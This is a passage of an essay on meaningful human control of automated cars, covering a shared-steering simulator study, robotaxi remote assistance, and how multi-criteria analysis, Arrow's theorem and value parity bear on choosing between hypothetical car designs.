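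A well-chosen domain improves tracking because the car stays out of places where it would respond badly to the relevant reasons. It helps tracing because designers and drivers have to know what the car is for. The restriction also makes the car less useful, especially for people who live outside the permitted area.

Moral limits are harder to program than a boundary on a map because people disagree about them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these limits to remain blurred and want people, not the software, to decide when an exception is justified. A restricted area therefore reduces but does not remove the need for an aware and responsible person.

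### Sharing the steering wheel

Shared control keeps the driver involved by letting the driver and the machine act at the same time. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the steering wheel. The driver feels the machine's steering as a pull on the wheel and can follow or resist it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider shared control a promising way to keep a person's role in balance. They adopt the rule that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control:

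responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

The driver in Design B has full authority to take over but may have lost track of the traffic, so their authority exceeds their ability. Shared steering might correct this by maintaining the driver's ability.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* used a driving simulator to compare haptic shared control with traded control, in which the driver and the machine take turns. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft's student and research community. They wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled only the steering, while the car kept to 50 km/h. On each 1.4-kilometre trip, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them.

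Each participant made one trip with fully manual steering and then four trips with each kind of control, in random order. Under traded control, the machine stopped steering entirely when the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, and it gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

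The researchers compared eight aspects of driving behaviour and found the predicted difference in four.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
| Greatest force the driver applied | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |

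The first two results may partly reflect how the researchers defined the measures. Under shared control, they counted an intervention whenever the driver and the machine began pushing in opposite directions. Under traded control, the machine did not interfere for at least a second after each intervention, so the driver had less to push against. The researchers also used different signals to detect a reaction in the two modes. The difference in time to collision is more convincing because they calculated it the same way in both modes, but it was the smallest of the four differences.

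After each automated trip, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They tended to rate shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as leads for further study. Participants felt fairly responsible under both kinds of control, with no clear difference. Shared steering may therefore help more with sub-condition (a) of tracing than with (b). Drivers in the Tesla interviews also seemed to meet (b) more easily than (a).

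Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. Of 15 predicted links between the two, the data confirmed only one: the more strongly the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was in fact following a path recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of any driver. Participants who reacted later also tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A smooth steering wheel could therefore make drivers confident without giving them the understanding that (a) requires.

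Each participant drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials and met a failure on every automated trip, so the study cannot show whether shared steering keeps drivers attentive after a hundred faultless trips. It also tested only cases in which the driver was right and the car was wrong. In city traffic, the car will sometimes see a cyclist the driver has missed, and shared steering then lets the driver pull the car off a safe path. Tracking could therefore get better or worse, depending on whether the driver or the car makes more mistakes and how strongly each can resist the other. Strong resistance by the car can also make drivers feel less responsible, as one participant did after being forced into certain moves.

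### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Design C has no driver, but a remote adviser can improve tracking by advising the car in confusing situations. For instance, if a police officer waves the car through a red light, the adviser can recognise the gesture and tell the car that an exception applies.

The American robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistance workers. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 vehicles. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The company said they give advice but do not steer or drive, and that only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped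 vehicle.

These limits on remote staff's authority also limit what they can contribute to tracing. An assistant who answers a single question about a blocked lane can take responsibility for that advice, but may know little about the car's software or the decision to send it down that street. Someone else, such as one of design C's safety officers, must still take responsibility for the service as a whole.

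US Senator Edward Markey began investigating remote assistance at seven companies in February 2026. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If cars do follow dangerous advice, the assistants have more power over them than the companies acknowledge, and need training and information suited to that power. Markey's office also argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards for a car with nobody at the wheel than for one with a human backup on board.

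The investigation found that the communication delay between car and remote assistant varied, and that companies were setting their own limits for it. At 30 km/h, a car travels more than 8 metres during a one-second delay, and further while the assistant thinks. Remote advice therefore suits a car that has stopped or can safely wait, and cannot replace good emergency braking.

Remote assistance also has drawbacks for the assistants and the public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Senator Markey's concern that assistants, some of whom work overseas, could put safety, national security and privacy at risk. The amount of labour also varies. Waymo would need about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks to keep 70 on duty day and night, or one employee for every 10 cars. Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026)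 gives a figure of 1.5 workers per car for Waymo's former competitor Cruise, although the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

A small remote staff is most likely to fail when many cars need help at once. Guillaud describes how driverless cars blocked traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in December and again on 4 July, when fireworks and traffic jams disrupted them. Suppose 300 of Waymo's 3,000 cars needed help at the same moment and each request took 2 minutes. Even if all 70 assistants were free, the last cars would wait 8 minutes for help, as would any buses and ambulances behind them.

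### Design D

The city car's team now develops design D, which is design B with two changes. The driver and the car steer together through the wheel, and the automated mode works only in a part of the city where the team has tested and approved each street.

The team tests D in the same 1,000 difficult situations as the other designs, including those outside the permitted area, because leaving these out would give D an easier test. D correctly handles 40 situations that B mishandled, mostly because the driver steers away from something the car has missed. It mishandles 40 others that B got right, because the driver pulls the car off a good path or makes a mistake while driving alone outside the area. D's tracking score is therefore the same as B's, 0.90.

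The tracing score rises from 0.70 to 0.82, so the driver meets both sub-conditions at 12 more moments in every 100. We assume that shared steering accounts for 8 of these and the smaller area, which has fewer kinds of junction to learn, for the other 4. The simulator study gives some reason to expect a gain from shared steering, but it does not support any particular figure.

D passes both minimums, 0.85 for tracking and 0.75 for tracing. With 1,000 test moments, the margin of error for tracing is about 2.4 percentage points, so even the lower end of the range is above the minimum. The same is true of tracking.

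Design D does at least as well as design B on both tracking and tracing, but neither score measures the free time its drivers give up. They must keep their hands on the wheel and cannot answer messages on the way to work, so a commuter who wanted B for the free time may see little reason to buy D.

### Has the conflict gone, or has someone else inherited it?

Van den Hoven and colleagues say that an innovation brings moral progress if it improves matters on every relevant value. Many innovations do not meet this standard. Modern farming, for example, produces more grain per hectare than before but less per unit of energy. The city car's team should apply the test to people as well as values, because a design can score better on tracking and tracing while leaving somebody outside the car worse off.

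The team can compare the new design with present traffic for everyone it affects. Anyone given a new duty must have the authority and ability to fulfil it, and anyone who had no say in the change must not face more danger, less freedom or a noticeably longer journey. If a design fails on either point, it has moved at least part of the problem elsewhere. If it passes on both and improves tracking or tracing without lowering the other, it has reduced the conflict. It has removed the conflict only if the team can now keep improving either condition without making the other harder to meet.

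The fenced lane fails because it forces pedestrians to take a detour. Remote assistance may pass on an ordinary day but fails in a blackout, when the assistants have more cars than they can handle and other road users are stuck behind those cars.

A design team can overlook small tasks that drivers used to do unnoticed. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who dozed off on the way home and woke to find firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. A taxi driver would probably have woken him on arrival. Without a driver, the task fell to the emergency services, who may have had more urgent calls.

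Design D does better on this test. Its driver takes on a duty to help with the steering, but has chosen the car and is able to fulfil that duty. The 40 situations that D newly mishandles still need a closer look. If most of them involve cyclists, because drivers steer too close to them, D has moved danger from pedestrians to cyclists even though its average has not changed. If the errors are spread more evenly and D is no more dangerous to anyone than the cars it replaces, it has reduced the conflict but not removed it, because raising tracking further by letting the car overrule the driver more often would probably lower tracing again.

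### What innovation cannot justify

Nobody knows whether a search for a better design will succeed. The company may hope that next year's display will add 0.05 to design B's tracing score, but B's score stays at 0.70 until tests confirm this. Van den Hoven and colleagues similarly say that someone has to establish separately whether precision weapons, one of their own examples, would destroy military targets while sparing civilians. The team should also set a date or a budget for its search, and give up on the car if no design has passed by then.

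An innovation can also create new dilemmas. Prenatal tests gave parents a difficult choice about whether to continue a pregnancy, and nuclear power reduced greenhouse gas emissions but left radioactive waste for later generations. Van den Hoven and colleagues acknowledge both cases and wonder whether a technology like prenatal testing satisfies Marcus's principle. Design D raises a smaller problem. If the company approves only the streets that are easiest for its car, wide new suburbs may get the service while crowded older districts do not.

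A search for better technology can distract people from solutions that need no new technology. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* makes this criticism of the Dutch contact-tracing app for COVID-19. An expert panel listed values for the app, and many people praised the result for respecting privacy and transparency, but the panel did not ask whether an app was the right solution. The city car's team could make the same mistake if its real aim is safer streets, since lower speeds for ordinary cars or a better bus service might achieve more.

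Companies may also use the promise of innovation to excuse early deployment. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept encountering new situations they had no script for. A company can learn from these situations, but the people on the street have not agreed to be part of that process.

*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that moral conflicts often result from earlier bad decisions. Governments that had cut their health budgets, for example, made themselves more likely to face terrible choices in a pandemic. If the company sells design B now, it may later have to choose between withdrawing a car that people depend on and leaving inattentive drivers on the road. Marcus's principle that people should avoid creating such situations counts against the launch. The duty to innovate therefore does not permit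 the company to sell a car that fails a minimum requirement on the promise of improving it later.

Some faults appear only on real streets. This justifies road tests under trained supervisors who meet both sub-conditions, which is different from selling the car to the public. Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths if automated cars are already safer than the cars they would replace. That is a serious reason to hurry, but only if the company has evidence that its cars are safer on the kind of streets where it wants to operate. With design D, it could start in a small area and add streets as the evidence comes in, repeating the tests for both minimums before each extension.

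## Choosing among acceptable designs with multi-criteria analysis

Design C, with its safety officers, and design D both meet the minimums for tracking and tracing. C scores higher on tracking (0.96 to 0.90), and D scores higher on tracing (0.82 to 0.80). The team can now trade tracking against tracing, which van de Poel allows once designs have met their minimums. Multi-criteria analysis is a family of methods for such choices. These methods score the options on several criteria and combine the scores to compare the options as a whole.

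### What weights do without minimums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight that expresses how much the criterion matters, and adds the results. If tracing has the weight *w* and tracking has the rest, a design's total is

(1 − *w*) × tracking + *w* × tracing.

Suppose the team had set no minimums and had applied this formula to its first three designs, with tracing scores that count only the operator.

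| Design | Total | *w* = 0.10 | *w* = 0.20 | *w* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: driver assistance | 0.80 + 0.15*w* | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.875 (best) |
| B: automation with the driver on call | 0.90 − 0.20*w* | 0.880 | 0.860 (best) | 0.800 |
| C: driverless car | 0.96 − 0.56*w* | 0.904 (best) | 0.848 | 0.680 |

C and B have the same total when 0.96 − 0.56*w* = 0.90 − 0.20*w*, which gives a weight of about 0.17. B and A have the same total at about 0.29. C therefore has the highest total below 0.17, B between 0.17 and 0.29, and A above 0.29.

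Each design has the highest total at some weight, although all three fail one of the minimums. At a weight of 0.10, C has a high total of 0.904, yet its passenger fails the tracing condition at 60 of every 100 moments. Good tracking makes up for this in the sum, which is wrong if both conditions are necessary. The sum also produces a winner even when the team should build none of the cars. An engineer with a favourite design could choose a weight that makes it win.

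### Design C against design D

With equal weights, C scores 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.88, and D scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.86. If *w* is the weight on tracing, the totals are equal when 0.96 − 0.16*w* = 0.90 − 0.08*w*, which gives *w* = 0.75. D scores higher only if tracing has more than that weight.

The team can reach the same result by asking how much of one value would compensate for a loss of the other. C scores 0.06 higher on tracking and D scores 0.02 higher on tracing, so D is better only if 0.01 of tracing is worth more than 0.03 of tracking. People can discuss this choice more sensibly in practical terms than as an abstract weight. C mishandles 60 fewer of 1,000 difficult situations, while D has an answerable person at 20 more of 1,000 moments.

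A direct trade-off also lets the team vary the rate at which it exchanges tracing for tracking. The team might value a hundredth of tracing at four hundredths of tracking when tracing is just above its minimum of 0.75, but at only one hundredth once tracing has reached 0.80. D's lead in tracing lies entirely above 0.80, so it would be worth two hundredths of tracking, and the team would choose C. A weighted sum uses the same rate everywhere, so it cannot reflect this difference.

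Both methods need scores on an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal differences in value. They also need a common unit, so that the team can say how many steps on one scale are worth one step on the other. The city car's scores are shares of situations and moments, and equal steps in a share may not be equally valuable.

A weight also has no meaning until the team has fixed the scales. Suppose the team rescales both scores so that 0 is the minimum and 1 is a perfect result. C then scores 0.73 for tracking and 0.20 for tracing, while D scores 0.33 and 0.28. D now wins only if tracing has a weight above 0.83, although neither car has changed. If a manager gives tracing 80 per cent of the weight, D wins on the original scales and C wins on the new ones.

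### Choosing by the worst score

Maximin selects the option whose worst score is highest. C's worst score is 0.80 and D's is 0.82, so maximin selects D.

Maximin gives a different result from the equal weights because it considers only each design's worst score, so C's large lead on tracking has no effect. Even if C handled all 1,000 difficult situations correctly and D handled only 850, maximin would still select D. The rule makes sense for a team that wants to avoid a weak point even if that means giving up almost any advantage elsewhere. But both designs have already passed the minimums, which protect against serious weaknesses, so there is less reason to make that sacrifice here.

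Maximin requires the team to compare levels across the two criteria, though not to measure them in a common unit. The team must be able to judge whether 0.82 for tracing is better or worse than 0.90 for tracking. If the team instead judges each score by its distance above the minimum, C scores 0.11 on tracking and 0.05 on tracing, while D scores 0.05 and 0.07. Both designs then have a worst result of 0.05, so maximin produces a tie.

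D's measured advantage in tracing may be due to chance. With 1,000 test moments for each design, the margin of error for the difference in tracing is about 3.4 percentage points, and the measured difference is only 2. The team would need about 3,000 moments per design to reduce the margin to 2 points. If the true tracing scores were equal, C would match D on tracing and beat it on tracking, so choosing between them would involve no trade-off between the two requirements. The 6-point difference in tracking is well outside its margin of error of about 2 points.

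The tracing score also depends on the choice of questions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* points out that researchers lack methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automated cars supports meaningful human control. A different but equally defensible set of questions could easily change the score by two hundredths.

### Putting a price on control

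Cost-benefit analysis expresses every gain and loss in money, so the team can include things that the two scores leave out, such as wages. Suppose design C's 12 safety officers cost 720,000 euros a year, or 12,000 euros for each of the 60 cars. If each car meets 100 difficult situations a year, C mishandles 4 and D mishandles 10. Ignoring all other differences, C's better tracking justifies the cost of the officers if avoiding one mishandled situation is worth at least 2,000 euros.

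That figure is useful because people can argue about it. But mishandled situations range from braking for a shadow, which delays the passenger by a few seconds, to failing to notice a child. The accuracy of a single average therefore depends on how well the team estimates how many situations of each kind will occur.

The method makes stronger assumptions about measurement than the others do. It assumes that safety and accountability can be measured in euros, on a scale with a true zero where twice the amount is supposed to represent twice the value. Van de Poel raises several doubts about this. An extra 100 euros means more to a poor person than to a rich one. People also ask for more money to give up a piece of nature than they would pay to keep it. If pedestrians react similarly to danger, the price of their safety will depend on whether an interviewer asks what they would pay for a safer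 car or what they would accept for a more dangerous one.

Analysts may also leave out what they cannot price. In a cost-benefit analysis of the original Delta plan, which would have closed the Eastern Scheldt, economists treated safety as something that money could not express and left out ecology. Their result could still show how much the country would pay for safety, but it could not help anyone choose between safety and the estuary's wildlife.

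For moral values, van de Poel generally prefers direct trade-offs to cost-benefit analysis and maximin. Direct trade-offs do not require prices, and they avoid maximin's awkward comparisons of levels and its occasional strange results. This is probably the best advice for C and D, since the question about 60 situations and 20 moments already includes all the useful information in the two scores.

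### Arrow's theorem in engineering

A team that distrusts units, levels and prices might want to only rank the designs on each value. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was studying how to combine voters' preferences, proved that rankings are not enough for a general method. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argues that the theorem applies fully to engineering, with criteria taking the place of voters.

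The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions. For a design team they amount to the following:

- The method works for any rankings that the values might produce.
- It always yields an overall ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every value ranks one design above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two designs depends only on how the values rank those two.
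- No single value decides every comparison on which it has a preference.

If there are at least two values and at least three designs, no method meets all five.

Majority voting among values can fail to identify a best design. Suppose a team compares designs X, Y and Z on tracking, tracing and cost. From best to worst, the order is X, Y, Z on tracking; Y, Z, X on tracing; and Z, X, Y on cost. X then beats Y on two of the three values, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so whichever design the team picks, another is better on most of the values.

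Other methods avoid cycles but break a different condition. Engineers often rescale scores so that the best design on each criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the city car's team does this for C and D and gives tracing a weight of 0.6, C scores 0.4 and D scores 0.6. Suppose a colleague then adds design E, with 0.88 for tracking and 0.76 for tracing. E is worse than both C and D on both conditions, so nobody would choose it. But adding it changes the bottom of each scale, so C now scores 0.80 and D scores 0.70, which reverses the choice between them. The team can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scales before it knows which designs it will compare.

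### What the theorem implies for two designs

Arrow's theorem requires at least three options, so it does not apply to the choice between C and D, though it will if a third acceptable design appears. Even with two designs, rankings alone don't help the team much. C ranks first on tracking and D ranks first on tracing, so a majority vote is a tie. A rule that uses only these rankings and treats both designs alike can break the tie only by always following the same value. That value would then outrank the other, and the team would no longer have a value conflict in van de Poel's sense.

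Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem matters for moral choices. Susan Hurley argued that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. For example, a car with seat belts always ranks above the same car without them on safety. On this view, it is unreasonable to require a method that can handle every possible ranking. Franssen considers a similar reply and notes that it would apply equally to an election after the votes are in, yet few people would accept a rule made up to fit those votes.

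Hurley's objection is strong for a team that already has its test results and needs to make only one decision. Franssen's answer is stronger for a team that wants to settle on its method before seeing the scores, so that nobody can adjust the method to favour a design. Such a team doesn't yet know how the values will rank its designs, so it needs a rule that works for many possible results.

The team can escape the theorem by using more information than rankings, but measuring each value on an interval scale is not enough. The measurements must also be comparable across values, as the economist Amartya Sen showed for voters' preferences. A common unit allows the team to use weighted sums and direct trade-offs, while common levels allow it to use maximin.

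Sen also argued that it can be justifiable, and even necessary, to use more than rankings when judging which option is best for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with counting votes, where rankings may be easier to defend. A design team that tries to serve everyone on the street has a task closer to judging what is best for society than to counting votes, so it has good reason to ask both which design is better and by how much.

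Examiners could also grade each design's tracking and tracing as excellent, good, acceptable or poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared grades can avoid Arrow's result without any numbers, but a similar result holds if people's standards for awarding a grade may differ widely. The city car's team would therefore still face the problem of common levels, because it would have to make sure that "good" tracking is comparable to "good" tracing.

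Another way to avoid this problem is to measure each value on a scale with a true zero and multiply the scores. This gives 0.768 for C and 0.738 for D, so C ranks first. Franssen doubts that values can be measured this way. We can show that a length has doubled by laying two equal rods end to end, but we have no similar way to combine two safe designs and get twice the value. The city car's scores do have a true zero, since a car might handle none of the situations, but they measure how many situations it handles, which is only an indirect measure of value.

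### Can anyone compare tracking with tracing?

A critic could object that tracking and tracing are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a shared scale. The team would then be inventing the weights, and its calculations would make these guesses look more precise than they are.

The objection does not show that designs are impossible to compare, though it is plausible because the two conditions concern such different things, a machine's behaviour and a person's understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a lack of exact measurement from the harder case in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Someone can be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say by how much. Similarly, if C led by 0.10 on tracking and D by only 0.001 on tracing, most people would prefer C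 without using a formula.

The usual argument that the harder case exists is the small improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's version, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it does not seem to. An engineer comparing the cars may likewise find neither C nor D better, and still find neither better after D's tracing score rises from 0.82 to 0.83. The improved D is better than the old one, so C and the old D cannot have been equally good.

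Philosophers explain such cases differently. Some think one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know enough to tell which. Others, including John Broome, attribute them to vagueness. It can be unclear whether a man with thin hair is bald, however carefully we count the hairs, and "better" may have similar unclear cases. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. Neither is more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal.

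Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang holds that one small difference cannot make comparable artists incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the line leads to the conclusion that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this resembles the argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove one at a time, since many small steps can add up to a large change.

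### What a designer should do about parity

Designers do not have to settle this debate, but it affects which choices count as justified. If a design must be at least as good as every alternative to be a justified choice, neither of two designs on a par qualifies. Sen's weaker rule requires only that no alternative is better, so designers may choose either. Chang also allows either choice if the designs are on a par, but thinks that no choice between truly incomparable options can be objectively rational.

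Chang says that when ordinary reasons do not settle a choice, people can create a new reason by committing themselves to one option. A city might commit itself to being a place where drivers remain involved, and choose design D for that reason. Such a commitment counts only after all other reasons have left the choice open, so it could not justify choosing design B, which fails a minimum requirement.

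The commitment also protects the team against drifting to a worse design. Suppose the team starts with C (0.96 and 0.80), switches to a slightly worse version of D that it considers on a par with C, and then switches to a slightly worse version of C (0.95 and 0.79) that it considers on a par with that version of D. Each switch seems acceptable, but the team ends up with a car that is worse than the first on both conditions. Broome thinks people may reverse an earlier decision if they disown it, but are in a puzzling position if they endorse both decisions at once. A written record of why the team chose C would make the contradiction harder to overlook.

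Teams that are unsure of the rate of exchange between tracking and tracing should try a range of weights before declaring parity. C beats D for every tracing weight from 0.30 to 0.70, so a team that considers only these weights reasonable can choose C without agreeing on an exact weight. If it also considers 0.80 reasonable, the weights no longer all favor C, and parity or vagueness becomes a serious possibility. On the present scores, the case for C is fairly strong, because D needs both an unusually high weight on tracing and a lead that the tests have not confirmed.

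### A published analysis of automated cars

*Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Bardaka and colleagues, 2021) uses multi-criteria analysis to compare four possible futures: no automated cars, automated cars without regulation, regulated cars that individuals or fleets could own, and regulated cars that only fleets could own. The criteria were 13 potential harms and eight potential benefits.

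The judgements came from 19 researchers in different disciplines at a workshop in North Carolina in February 2020. They answered surveys in three waves using the Delphi method, in which participants learn the group's results before answering again. The experts weighted the criteria in one survey, and in a later one their weights had to total 100 per cent. They also rated the harms and benefits on both a 4-point and a 10-point scale, to reduce any bias from a particular scale.

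The results suggested that both regulated options would be less likely to cause harm than having no automated cars or leaving them unregulated. They are evidence of what a varied group of experts thought in 2020, before most of today's robotaxi services existed, not a measurement of harm. The study also compares ways of introducing cars rather than designs, so it does not show how to trade tracking against tracing. If 21 criteria were weighted equally, each would have less than 5 per cent of the total weight. Accountability could therefore have little effect on the result if a team listed it as a single criterion, which is another reason to give it a separate minimum.

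Work on tracking also uses weights. Like Suryana's method for choosing a car's path, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores possible paths by how well they fit people's reasons. The weights are adjustable, so before the car sets off, someone has to decide how much legality counts against comfort or efficiency.

### Who may set the weights?

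A company benefits if its own accountability has a low weight. Suppose the operator of design C wants to spend less on training its safety officers and more on cameras. Tracking would rise from 0.96 to 0.97 and tracing would fall from 0.80 to 0.76. The car would still pass both minimums. With a weight of 0.10 on tracing, the total rises from 0.944 to 0.949, and the change looks like an improvement. With equal weights, the total falls from 0.880 to 0.865.

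Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation with different assumptions to find out when the result changes. Here it changes at a tracing weight of 0.20. If the company publishes that figure, anyone who thinks tracing deserves more weight will know to object. The public cannot tell from the total of 0.949 alone that the improvement depends on how little weight the company gives its own accountability.

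The company can also gain from a high weight on tracing. Under design C its own safety officers answer for the cars, while under design D the driver does. A company that wanted to avoid blame might therefore argue for a weight on tracing above 0.75, which selects D, and present this as concern for human responsibility. Reviewers should ask who gains from each proposed weight instead of assuming that a high weight on tracing is always less selfish.

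Researchers sometimes set all the weights themselves, without involving outsiders, as the five authors did in *Assessing the Readiness of Greece for Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2020). They used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons of criteria, to weight the criteria within four categories and then the categories themselves. Each category contained between six and eight criteria, and the authors did not correct for the difference because it was small. But if the categories were equally important, a criterion in a group of six would receive on average a third more weight than one in a group of eight. Whoever draws up the list of criteria can therefore influence the weights before anyone discusses them.

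Five authors may reasonably set the weights for a first study of a country's readiness, but a decision about which cars may drive past a school needs a broader group. FAME's *Stakeholder engagement and MCA in CCAM* (2025), a European guide to evaluating automated mobility, recommends identifying everyone with a stake in a project. Besides the project team, they can include outside experts, public bodies, companies and representatives of vulnerable groups, with attention to factors such as age, gender, digital literacy and where people live. The guide then describes techniques for turning their preferences into weights.

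Consulting more people does not remove their disagreements. *Ranking the criteria for autonomous vehicle adoption from different stakeholders' viewpoints* (2026) ranks criteria separately for users, legislators, operators and manufacturers, which at least keeps such disagreements visible. Averaging the groups' weights can hide them. Suppose the company proposes a weight of 0.10 on tracing, while pedestrians, drivers and the city each propose 0.80. The company's extreme weight pulls the average down to 0.625, which selects C, although the other three groups' weights all select D. The median, or middle value, is 0.80, which selects D and would be much harder for one group to shift.

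Some groups may also deserve more say than others. Pedestrians bear much of the danger if tracking is poor, even though they did not buy the car. Drivers of design D would have to answer for what the car does, so they should have a say in how much accountability they take on. The company knows the technology best and can explain what each score means, but this gives it no special authority to decide how much other people's safety or its own accountability should count.

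If the groups' weights still fall on both sides of 0.75 after discussion, further calculation will not produce a winner they all accept. An elected city council could then choose between C and D and explain its choice in public. People who disagreed would know whom to hold responsible and could vote the council out.
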